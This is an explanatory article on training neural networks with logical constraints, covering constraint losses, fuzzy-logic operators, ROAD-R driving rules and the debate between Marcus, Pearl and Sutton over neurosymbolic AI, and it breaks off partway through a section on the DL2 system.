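# Training neural networks with logical constraints: learning from unlabelled and noisy data, and whether reasoning belongs in training

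## What does it mean to add logical knowledge to a training loss?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters. Training sets those parameters, usually from labelled examples, such as photographs marked with the names of the things in them. But people also know general facts that no single label contains, for instance that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. Methods for learning with logical constraints use such facts in training too. Researchers write the fact as a logical formula, measure how far the network's predictions are from satisfying it, and train the network to reduce that distance along with its ordinary errors. These methods belong to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic.

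Combining logic with neural networks is older than modern deep learning. The survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022) describes KBANN, a system from 1989 that turned a set of rules directly into neurons and connections. Many later methods change the network's training instead of its structure. The survey groups the motives for doing this into better accuracy, learning from less data, and guaranteed compliance with the rules.

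A neural network can break simple rules even when every label it trains on obeys them. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) showed this in *ROAD-R*, using 22 street videos of about eight minutes each, filmed from a self-driving car. Every box drawn around an object carries some of 41 labels for what the object is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 rules that hold for every labelled box, then trained six of the leading video models of the time on the labels alone. More than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule, and all six models sometimes labelled a light both red and green.

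### How a network learns from a loss

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score for each label. A sigmoid function turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1, which suits labels that can occur together, such as "car" and "turning left". A softmax function turns all the scores together into positive numbers that add up to 1, which suits a choice between exclusive classes, such as the ten digits. Researchers commonly read both outputs as probabilities.

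A loss is a number that measures how bad the predictions are. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times. Since the same parameters process every image, a correction made on one image also shifts the predictions on others.

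All of this requires a loss that changes smoothly as the probabilities change. Gradient descent can't use a yes-or-no result for whether a rule was broken, because such a result has no slope. Most of the technical work in the field goes into replacing that result with a number that varies smoothly.

### Missing, vague and wrong labels

Labelling data costs money, and annotators make mistakes when they get tired. Zhou (2017), in *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, divides the resulting problems into three types. Supervision is incomplete when only some examples have labels, as when someone downloads a huge number of images but can pay to annotate only a few. It is inexact when the labels are coarser than the task requires, such as a label for the whole image when the aim is to find each object in it. It is inaccurate when some labels are wrong, because the annotator was careless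 or the image was hard to make out. Zhou notes that the three often occur together in practice. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026), in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, still define the field by these three types.

Semi-supervised learning is one response to incomplete supervision. It uses a small labelled set and a large unlabelled one, without asking a person for more labels. Zhou uses a picture to explain how unlabelled examples can help. If a test point lies exactly halfway between one positive point and one negative point, and there are no other points, any prediction is a guess. If unlabelled points are then added that form a cloud around the positive point and the test point together, "positive" becomes the sensible answer. This argument depends on similar inputs having similar labels, and Zhou warns that unlabelled data can also make a model worse.

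A logical rule supplies a different kind of information, about which outputs can go together whatever the input looks like. In *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) compare it to a supervisor who has no description of the picture a pupil is looking at, but has general knowledge about the kinds of things in it. The supervisor can't give the right answer, but can object when the pupil's answer makes no sense. The supervisor can also make this objection when the picture has a wrong label.

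### Rules as formulas

Propositional logic deals with statements that are either true or false, joined by "not", "and" and "or". In the driving data, each label gives one statement about each box, such as "this object is a car" or "this object is moving towards us". An assignment of true or false to every statement is often called a world. With n statements there are 2ⁿ worlds, and a formula divides them into those that satisfy it and those that don't.

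An implication, "if A then B", has an antecedent (A) and a consequent (B). It is false only when A is true and B is false, so it means the same as "not A, or B". An implication with a false antecedent therefore counts as true. For example, the rule "if something is crossing, then it is a pedestrian or a cyclist" holds trivially for a parked van, because the van is not crossing.

Many rules apply to every object and begin with "for all". The survey's example, from an image collection that includes sharks and trout, has two such rules, "for all x, if x is a shark then x is a fish" and "for all x, if x is a shark then x is not a trout". When such a rule concerns one object at a time, applying it in training means checking a copy for each object.

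Of the 243 driving rules, 214 simply forbid two labels from occurring together. Forty-one labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, and the rules leave just under five million of them. Giunchiglia and colleagues left out "Pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also left out "Nothing can move towards and away from the car at the same time" because some of the human labels were mistaken and broke it, and they chose to keep the labels and drop the rule. A formula in this kind of training works as a claim that certain combinations never occur, and where the claim is false, the penalty pushes the network towards errors.

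### The common objective

Nearly every method that puts rules into the loss has the same outline:

total loss = data loss + λ × constraint loss

The data loss is the ordinary one, which measures disagreement with the given labels. The constraint loss grows as the predictions violate the rule, and λ is a weight that the researcher picks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, present theirs in just this way, as an extra term that plugs into an existing loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, write out the semi-supervised version, which in slightly simplified notation is

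total loss = (1/m) Σ ℓ(x, y) + λ · (1/u) Σ c(x)

The first sum runs over m labelled examples, each an input x with its label y. The second runs over u unlabelled inputs. The function ℓ compares the prediction for x with y, and c measures how far the prediction for x breaks the rule. The second sum does not use y, so the network can learn from unlabelled data. Researchers can also compute c on the labelled examples. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, computed both ℓ and c on the same street videos.

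The two terms are closely related because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a label is itself a very simple constraint. The formula "this is a car" contains one statement, and the loss they derive for that formula is proportional to the cross-entropy for the label "car". A rule is then a kind of partial label that leaves several answers open.

The constraint loss is of little use alone. A network that always assigned probability zero to every action label would satisfy every rule that two actions cannot occur together, but it would detect nothing. The data loss has to prevent this, so the weight λ on the constraint loss matters. At zero the rule has no effect, and as λ grows without limit the rule becomes a hard requirement. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried weights of 1, 10 and 100 for their driving rules and never got their best accuracy at 100.

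### A traffic light that moves

One of the 243 driving rules reads "a traffic light cannot move towards", meaning towards the car with the camera. Suppose that a model looks at one object in one unlabelled frame and gives "traffic light" a probability of 0.8 and "moving towards us" a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, so that the chance of both is the product of the two numbers, the four possible worlds have these probabilities:

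| Traffic light? | Moving towards us? | Probability | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | no |
| yes | no | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | yes |
| no | yes | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | yes |
| no | no | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | yes |

The prediction breaks the rule with probability 0.48 and keeps it with probability 0.52. Taking the negative logarithm, as cross-entropy does, gives a penalty of −log 0.52, or about 0.65. (This is the semantic loss of Xu and colleagues; methods based on fuzzy logic, which treats the outputs as degrees of truth, compute other penalties from the same two numbers.)

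There are two ways to lower the penalty, which equals the probability of the forbidden world. If "moving towards us" drops to 0.1 and "traffic light" stays at 0.8, the penalty is 0.08. If "traffic light" drops to 0.1 and "moving towards us" stays at 0.6, the penalty is 0.06. Both satisfy the rule almost equally well, although the first describes a stationary traffic light and the second describes an approaching object that the model had mistaken for one. In *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) conclude more generally, from a similar example with a red and a green light, that a constraint determines which worlds are possible and any preference among those has to come from the data.

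Gradient descent, however, lowers both probabilities at once, before the data can show which prediction is wrong, and it lowers them at different rates. Let t be the probability of "traffic light" and m that of "moving towards us", so that the penalty is −log(1 − tm). Its slope with respect to t is m/(1 − tm), which here is 1.15, and its slope with respect to m is t/(1 − tm), or 1.54. Each slope is proportional to the other probability, so the less confident prediction falls faster. That seems reasonable if the model's confidence is a fair guide to its accuracy. But if the object is really an approaching bus with a red lamp on it, the penalty lowers the correct label, "moving towards us", faster than the wrong one, "traffic light".

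Suppose someone has labelled this object a traffic light but has not recorded whether it moves. The data loss is now −log t, and its slope of −1.25 pushes t upwards. With λ = 1, this nearly cancels the rule's downward push on t, leaving a slight upward push, while m still falls. The label therefore leads training to resolve the conflict by lowering m. With λ = 2, the rule's push is stronger at first, and t falls despite the label until m has dropped to roughly 0.4. Both settings can end with t near 1 and m near 0, but the larger weight first worsens the prediction on the one fact that someone had checked.

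This also indicates that the benefit on unlabelled frames has to come from what the network learned from labelled ones, since the rule cannot identify a traffic light. If the network already recognises traffic lights fairly well, the rule can help it predict the label "moving towards us" on frames that nobody has annotated. Training on the rule will also spread errors to that label when the network is confidently wrong about traffic lights.

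### Restricting outputs and linking concepts to answers

In the driving example, the rule restricts the network's outputs. People want those outputs for their own sake, some of them have labels, and the same rule holds on every frame.

Formulas can also help a network learn facts that nobody has labelled. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) give the example of a network that reads two handwritten digits when the training data give only their sum. The digits are concepts, which are intermediate facts that the network has to predict without labels. The formula "first digit plus second digit equals the sum" connects them to the answer, which is labelled. This is indirect supervision, and in Zhou's terms it is a case of inexact labels.

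When the label is the sum of two digits, how much it narrows down the digits depends on the sum. A sum of 0 leaves only one possible pair. A sum of 3 leaves four pairs out of a hundred (0 and 3, 1 and 2, 2 and 1, 3 and 0), and a sum of 9 leaves ten. The loss for a sum of 3 is the negative logarithm of the total probability that the network gives to the four pairs. An untrained network that gives every digit a probability of 0.1 gives the four pairs a total of 0.04, for a loss of 3.22. No separate data loss is needed, because the sum is the only label and the formula already connects it to the network's digit predictions.

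The same formula can serve in either role. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2025) builds a toy traffic light from two images of handwritten digits, one for the red lamp and one for the green, where 1 means "on" and 0 means "off". The formula is "at most one lamp is on". On a real road this would be true of every frame, but in the paper's data it is true of only some pairs, and each pair's label records whether it is. A "false" label determines both digits, since both lamps must be on, while a "true" label leaves three possibilities.

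### Training and prediction

A rule can also be applied after training. In constrained prediction, a program changes the trained network's output until it satisfies the rule. Suppose the road model reports every label with a probability above 0.5, and this includes both "traffic light" and "moving towards us", which the rule forbids together. The program must delete one, and might delete "moving towards us" because it is less probable. The output then satisfies the rule, but the network is unchanged and may make the same error on the next frame.

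Training with a constraint loss, by contrast, changes the network and therefore its predictions on inputs that nobody has checked, but it guarantees nothing about any particular output. In the driving experiments, constraint losses raised accuracy for most of the models without significantly reducing the number of predictions that broke a rule. Anyone who needs certainty, the last of the survey's three motives, has to enforce the rule at prediction time as well, or build it into the network's output layer so that it applies during both training and prediction. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares a built-in design with the weighted penalty, which it calls a soft constraint.

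## Why did critics of deep learning ask for logic, and how have their arguments fared?

In January 2018 two prominent critics published papers on what neural networks lacked. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, listed ten problems with deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, argued that a system that only fits data can't reason about actions. Van Krieken and colleagues cite both papers as motivation for making reasoning part of learning, and mention a concern that progress will halt if nobody deals with these shortcomings.

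The two papers make several separate claims, and some have held up much better than others. The remedy also depends on which claims one accepts.

### The forecast that progress would stall

Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, suggested that deep learning might be approaching its limits. He compared it to a power screwdriver, which is useful in a toolbox that also needs hammers and wrenches, and he didn't want researchers to abandon it. He thought deep learning works when there is plenty of data, a limited set of categories, and test cases that closely resemble the training cases, and that much of human thinking meets none of these conditions.

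Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on learning by trial and error, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge into a system, see it improve for a while, and then lose to a more general method that uses far more computation. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton says this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, while most researchers design their methods as if the amount available were fixed.

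Sutton's forecast has been right so far. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). The model had attempted about 4,000 problems (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. Even at that rate, a technology that had hit a wall in 2018 would not be solving research problems in 2026.

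It is harder to say whether these results also count against logic. Hybrids had early successes in mathematics, such as AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for Olympiad geometry that joined a language model to a symbolic deduction engine. But Scientific American reported that OpenAI's team used a general-purpose reasoning model for the 2025 Olympiad. The model that later settled an 80-year-old geometry problem was also general-purpose, and OpenAI had not trained it specifically for mathematics or for searching through proof strategies, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a model that found the arguments, helped people prepare manuscripts, and then translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a program can check proofs. The symbolic checker confirmed reasoning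 that the network had already done, but this doesn't show whether such checkers were used in its training.

Marcus objected on X in 2026 that nobody knew how many problems the models had tried and failed to solve, and that success on highly verifiable mathematics need not carry over to anything else. The October release included the number attempted, which resolved the first objection. The second still has some merit, because a program can check a proof line by line but nothing comparable exists for a description of a street scene.

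### Hunger for data

Marcus illustrated deep learning's need for large amounts of data with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears this definition can immediately say whether they have a schmister, and whether their best friend does. Deep learning in 2018 could not learn an abstraction from a definition and needed thousands or millions of examples instead. A well-known image classifier from 2012 had 60 million parameters and was trained on about a million images.

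Marcus's criticism is out of date as a claim about what networks can do. A language model in 2026 can apply the definition of "schmister" as soon as it is given one in a prompt. It can also answer the common-sense questions that Marcus thought deep learning couldn't, such as whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. The criticism holds up better as a claim about efficiency, because the model can do this only after training on vastly more text than any person reads. Marcus allowed that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique. Developers have come close enough to that condition for many purposes involving text, but not for robots or for a hospital with a few hundred scans of a rare disease.

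Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who works on robots, gives some of the most striking figures in favour of adding symbols. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Scientific American feature first published in *Nature* in November 2025, describes her work on answering questions about pictures. A neural network recognises the objects in a scene, such as a red rubber ball and a green glass cube, and a symbolic algorithm then answers questions like "is the rubber object behind the green object?" Mao says that a purely neural system needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task, while hers needs a tenth as many and still reaches 92% with only 7,000.

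These savings in data are large, but the task suits logic unusually well because its questions break down into exact steps. The symbolic algorithm also does the relational reasoning every time the system answers a question, so the network only has to learn visual perception. With a constraint loss, the network has to do both itself once training ends. Mao's figures are good evidence that some hybrids need less data, but weak evidence of how much data a constraint loss would save.

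### Putting in what people already know

Marcus also complained that deep learning had no straightforward way to take in existing knowledge. His example was a system that learned to predict how towers of blocks fall. Nobody had given it Newton's laws, so it had to approximate them from pixels. Marcus thought part of the difficulty was that networks store correlations between features rather than general statements such as "all men are mortal".

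Constraint losses address this complaint more directly than any other complaint in the two papers. Van Krieken and colleagues point out that a single formula can express a fact about a whole domain, and the loss passes that fact to the network. Sutton advises against this. He told *Nature* in 2025 that the bitter lesson still applies, and that adding a "symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

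Marcus and Sutton agree, however, that a little built-in structure can help, though they disagree about how much and how specific it should be. Both mention convolution, a way of wiring a network so that it treats an object the same wherever it appears in an image. Marcus cites it as a rare case of prior knowledge that researchers did build in. Sutton lists it among the few ideas that survived when computer vision discarded its older, hand-designed methods.

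Chess suggests one might draw the line between rules and strategy. The researchers who lost in 1997 had tried to encode human insight about how to play well. The winning program still had the rules of chess built in, because it couldn't have searched through legal moves without them. Stockfish, the best chess program today, pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of allowable moves, as Scientific American notes. A constraint like "a traffic light cannot move towards the car" is closer to a rule of chess than to advice on strategy, and it remains true however much computation is available.

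More computation could make a constraint unnecessary, though, if a larger network learns the same fact from data. Sutton also warns that building in knowledge takes up researchers' time, as writing the 243 driving rules did. He concedes that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, which is often what matters to someone with a product to ship or a small dataset. A constraint loss is also easier to remove than most built-in knowledge, because setting its weight to zero leaves an ordinary network.

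Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern deep learning, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. The feature quotes only that word and doesn't give his reasons. If his worry is that gradient descent can't use a value that is simply true or false, replacing that value with a number that varies smoothly answers the objection in principle, though how well this works in practice depends heavily on how the number is defined.

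Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, raises a problem that no choice of function will solve, which is that much of what people know has exceptions. Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in 1984, tried to write common sense down as logic and now holds more than 25 million axioms. In an example from Scientific American, it infers that you would smile on seeing your daughter from the premises that daughters are children, that parents love their children and that people smile when they see someone they love. But some parents don't love their children, and people don't always smile when they see someone they love. If each of those two generalisations held nine times in ten, independently, both would hold only 81% of the time, and longer chains would do worse. Kaelbling thinks that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea", though she still sees a use for symbols, which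 she says help a system carry knowledge from one situation to another.

One of Marcus's examples of knowledge that is hard to put into a network was "dogs have four legs", a rule with exceptions. When such a rule is used in a constraint loss, the network is penalised for correctly predicting an exception, which is why Giunchiglia and colleagues left out the rule about pedestrian crossings. The method suits facts that are true by definition, because of physics or because of how the labels were designed, and these are a small part of what people know.

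### Beyond the training data

Marcus considered poor generalisation the deepest of the problems he raised, and traced this concern to an experiment he ran in 1997. He trained small networks to copy binary numbers from input to output, using only even numbers as examples. The networks learned to copy these and some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network would return 14 (1110). Every even number ends in 0, so the last digit was 0 in every training example, and nothing in training taught the network to output a 1 there.

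Adding a rule to the loss would do little to fix this. Suppose the researcher adds the constraint "the output equals the input" and computes it on the same even numbers. The network already satisfies the constraint there, so nothing changes. If the researcher also applies the constraint to unlabelled odd numbers, the network can learn to copy them too, but only because they are now part of the training data. A constraint loss can usefully extend training to unlabelled cases, but beyond those cases the network relies on the same generalisation that Marcus distrusted.

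One example from 2018 was a system that played the video game Breakout but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height. Another was a set of sixteen models that answered questions about a text, whose accuracy dropped from 75% to 36% when researchers inserted a distracting sentence. Similar failures still occur, particularly in robotics. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a 2026 experiment by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz, in which a hybrid system succeeded on 95% of attempts at a task with three blocks, compared with 34% for the best purely neural model. With a fourth block, which none of the systems had encountered in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models failed every time.

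### Cause and effect

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, makes a more abstract argument that doesn't depend on the state of the technology. He sorts questions into three levels. Association questions are about what we can infer from one observation about another, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste also tend to buy floss. Intervention questions are about what will happen if we act, for example by doubling the price. Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened if we had acted differently. No amount of information from one level can answer questions from a higher one.

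A made-up example shows why. Suppose half of all patients have a mild form of a disease and half a severe form, and hospital records give these figures:

| Form of disease | Share who take the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20% | 90% | 80% |
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 40% |

Overall, 58% of the patients who took the drug recover, against 72% of those who didn't. A network trained on the records without the form of the disease would correctly learn that taking the drug predicts a worse outcome. Yet the drug helps both groups, and looks harmful only because doctors prescribe it mainly to the severe cases. To predict what would happen if everyone took it, one has to average the recovery rates over all patients:

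P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, form) × P(form)

This gives 70% if everyone takes the drug and 60% if nobody does. The "do" is Pearl's notation for acting, as opposed to observing.

The calculation is right only if severity influenced who took the drug. Suppose instead that doctors gave out the drug at random, and that it turned mild cases into severe ones. The records could contain the same numbers, but the drug really would lower recovery from 72% to 58%. The data alone cannot show which case is true, so someone has to supply the direction of cause and effect from outside.

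Pearl, like Marcus, concludes that learning needs knowledge that the data don't contain, but he means causal knowledge. An ordinary logical implication has no causal direction. "If it has rained, there is mud" means the same in logic as "if there is no mud, it has not rained", although clearing away the mud doesn't change whether it has rained. Adding either formula to a loss penalises outputs that combine rain with no mud, which leaves the network at the level of association. Pearl's remedy is the structural causal model, which combines a graph of what influences what with equations and rules for reasoning about interventions. He also sees this as a remedy for poor generalisation, because he argues that a system can't cope reliably with a changed environment unless it has a causal model of that environment.

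He wrote in 2018 that no learning machine could answer a question like "What if we ban cigarettes?" Language models now routinely answer such questions. This doesn't refute the hierarchy, because their training text is full of reports of experiments and people's explanations of causes, both of which contain information from the higher levels. The limit still applies to a network that learns only from passive observations, as most image classifiers do.

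### Reliability

Marcus also argued that deep learning gives good approximations, but that nobody can fully trust its individual answers. His examples included a 3D-printed turtle that a network mistook for a rifle. A milder form of this claim has survived, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for it. The exam contains 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four close variants.

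The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, sixteen in a row would happen only 61% of the time. The models did better because their errors cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and half from questions that it got wrong only on some attempts.

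The percentages probably overstate how often these models fail at simple things, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had got it wrong. Individual volunteers were right only 91% of the time on the questions they tried. Still, as Marcus argued, it is hard to build on a system that is right 97% of the time if you can't tell which 3% of its answers are wrong.

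The kinds of error the models made are less favourable to the case for logic. About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and directions or miscounted objects. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, though only two of the final 136 families test it. More time to reason helped the models a great deal on symbolic tasks but very little on images. With Gemini 4 Carbon, lowering the reasoning effort cut the sixteen-in-a-row score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. Marcus had proposed combining deep learning, "which excels at perceptual classification", with symbolic systems that excel at inference, but on these questions the networks are better at inference than at perception.

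One pattern does fit the older critique. In 8% of wrong answers, the model missed the detail the researchers had changed and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise.

### Symbols need perception

Logic has the opposite weakness. A program can't apply a rule about pedestrians if it can't tell which pixels show one. Van Krieken and colleagues connect this to what the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem in 1990. The symbols in a logical system mean something to the people who wrote them, but nothing inside the system connects them to the world. Purely symbolic systems also cope badly with noise and ambiguity, which all sensory data contain.

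A neural network can supply the missing link by taking an image and returning a number for how far "pedestrian" applies to it. Logic and the network then each make up for what the other lacks, which is perhaps a better argument for combining them than any complaint about deep learning alone. But the combination still depends on how well the network links symbols to images. If the network miscounts the mugs, a rule can at most reject an impossible count, and it can't identify which of the possible counts is right. A network can also attach the wrong meaning to a symbol while satisfying every rule about it.

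### From the critique to a remedy

The arguments from Marcus and Pearl that have held up don't imply that anyone should add a penalty to the loss. Marcus suggested four directions: learning without labels, hybrids with symbolic systems, ideas from human psychology, and harder challenges for the field. Constraint losses are one type of hybrid, but most of his examples were of other types, such as networks that learn to operate an external memory or run small programs.

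Belle and Marcus (2026) renew the case for logic in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*. They list six limits of purely neural models, largely repeating the complaints of 2018, and argue that scaling alone will not overcome them. Their survey of the field includes constraining the loss alongside knowledge graphs, logic programs with neural parts, methods that learn programs from data, and language models that translate a question into formulas for a separate solver. They think such combinations are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

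Belle and Marcus define neurosymbolic AI so broadly that this claim is hard to test. They include AlphaGeometry and language models that call a code interpreter, although they acknowledge some debate about the latter. By that definition most leading AI products are already neurosymbolic, so the success of these products doesn't favour any particular method. Neither does a 2025 survey of members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The vast majority said that neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence, but one can agree with that without wanting to change the loss function. Mathematical results from 2026 count against Belle and Marcus's narrower claim that language models will unavoidably need a separate logical solver.

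The critics claim little for constraint losses. They note that a network may not obey the rules in its loss once training is over, so the method doesn't provide guarantees, the lack of which is one of their six complaints. They also say that combining networks with symbols does not by itself address causality. A constraint loss is a natural remedy for the two complaints that known facts are hard to insert and that training needs so many labelled examples. Even for these there are alternatives, since a user can now write the facts into a prompt, and a developer can start from a network already trained on a great deal of other data.

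## How does fuzzy logic turn a broken rule into a correction?

Ordinary logic has only two truth values, so it can't evaluate a rule when a network gives "chair" 0.9 and "cushion" 0.5. Fuzzy logic allows a statement to be true to any degree from 0 to 1, and replaces "and", "or" and "if-then" with functions of these numbers. These functions combine the network's outputs into one truth value for the whole rule. Gradient descent can then raise that value, and the slopes of the functions determine which outputs change and by how much. Different functions therefore produce different corrections from the same broken rule.

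### Three versions of "and", "or" and "if-then"

Let a, b and c be the truth values of statements A, B and C. "Not A" is usually 1 − a. For "and", mathematicians accept any function that ignores the order and grouping of its inputs, never falls when an input rises, and returns a when the other input is 1. They call such a function a t-norm. Each t-norm has a matching "or", because "A or B" means the same as "A and B are not both false". The three best-known families are these:

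| | A and B | A or B | If A then C, rewritten form | If A then C, threshold form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, c) | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ac | 1 if a ≤ c, otherwise c/a |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + c, 1) | min(1 − a + c, 1) |

In the rewritten form, "if A then C" becomes "not A, or C". In the threshold form, the rule's truth value is the largest number x for which "A and x" is no truer than C, so the rule is fully true whenever C is at least as true as A. The two forms are the same in Łukasiewicz logic.

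All these functions agree with ordinary logic when every input is exactly 0 or 1, but they can differ a lot from each other in between. If A and B are both 0.5, "A and B" is 0.5 under Gödel, 0.25 under product and 0 under Łukasiewicz.

Several systems build their losses this way. Logic Tensor Networks, introduced in 2016, use neural networks to compute the truth of each property and relation in a formula. Researchers have used them to describe the objects in a scene and how they relate. Semantic Based Regularization applies the same idea to kernel machines, an older kind of classifier, using threshold implications and averaging over the examples. Van Krieken and colleagues group these systems as Differentiable Fuzzy Logics and compare the functions they use.

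### A chair and its parts

Their running example is a picture with two objects. The network gives 0.9 to "object 1 is a chair" and 0.95 to "object 2 is part of object 1", but only 0.5 to "object 2 is a cushion" and 0.1 to "object 2 is an armrest". The rule is that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Someone who knew this rule and trusted the two confident predictions would conclude that object 2 is probably a cushion.

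With the product functions and the rewritten implication, the calculation goes as follows:

- antecedent, "chair and part of it": 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855
- consequent, "cushion or armrest": 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55
- whole rule: 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55 = 0.615

The slope of 1 − a + ac with respect to the consequent is a, or 0.855. With respect to the antecedent it is −(1 − c), or −0.45. Training can therefore make the rule truer by raising the consequent or by lowering the antecedent, and raising the consequent is nearly twice as effective here. Multiplying through by the slopes of "and" and "or" gives the slope for each of the four predictions. The other two families give quite different results:

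| | Truth of the rule | Chair | Part of | Cushion | Armrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Product | 0.615 | −0.428 | −0.405 | 0.770 | 0.428 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.75 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Gödel raises only "cushion", as the sensible supervisor would. Product raises "cushion" most, but also raises "armrest" and lowers both confident predictions. Łukasiewicz changes all four equally, regardless of how sure the network was of each prediction.

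If each prediction moves by a tenth of its product slope, "cushion" rises to 0.577 and "armrest" to 0.143, while "part of" falls to 0.910 and "chair" to 0.857. The rule's truth rises from 0.615 to 0.717. If object 1 is a chair, part of that increase comes from lowering the correct "chair" prediction.

### "For all" over many examples

The rule applies to every ordered pair of objects, including each object paired with itself, so two objects make four pairs. The other three pairs satisfy the rule almost completely, because the network gives scores near zero to any object being part of itself and to the chair being part of the cushion. Multiplying the rule's truth values for the four pairs gives 0.612 for the whole rule.

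Treating "for all" as one long "and" works for four pairs but causes numerical problems with thousands. If a thousand copies each have a truth value of 0.9, their product is about 10⁻⁴⁶, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. The usual remedy is to add the logarithms instead. The slope for each copy is then 1/x, where x is its truth value, so a copy at 0.1 has ten times the slope of a copy at 1. This sum has the same form as cross-entropy with "true" as the label for every copy.

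Gödel logic interprets "for all" as the minimum, so training corrects only the copy of the rule that is least satisfied. If the rule is "all ravens are black" and someone has thrown red paint over a raven, that copy may be the one for the painted raven, which the network correctly identified as a raven that isn't black.

For n copies of the rule, Łukasiewicz's version has a nonzero slope only when the average truth value exceeds (n − 1)/n, which is 99% for a hundred copies. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that only one in n! of all possible inputs meets this condition, or about one in 3.6 million for ten copies. Removing the cut-off at zero and rescaling turns the formula into a plain average, which always has a slope. A variant based on the root of the mean squared error also gives more weight to the copies that break the rule most.

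### Rules about numbers

Some constraints compare quantities. Fischer, Balunović and colleagues (2019), in *DL2*, describe a system that translates comparisons directly into a loss, without first turning them into degrees of truth. A loss of 0 means that the constraint holds, and there is no upper limit:

- "x is at most y" becomes max(x − y, 0), the amount by which x is too large
- "A and B" becomes the sum of the two losses
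- "A or B" becomes their product, which is zero as soon as either one is

"x = y" means "x ≤ y and y ≤ x". DL2 has no function for "not", so it rewrites the formula until each "not" applies to a single comparison, then reverses that comparison. For example, "not (x ≤ y)" becomes "y < x". DL2 also has no separate "if-then", according to *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems* (2023), and writes "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

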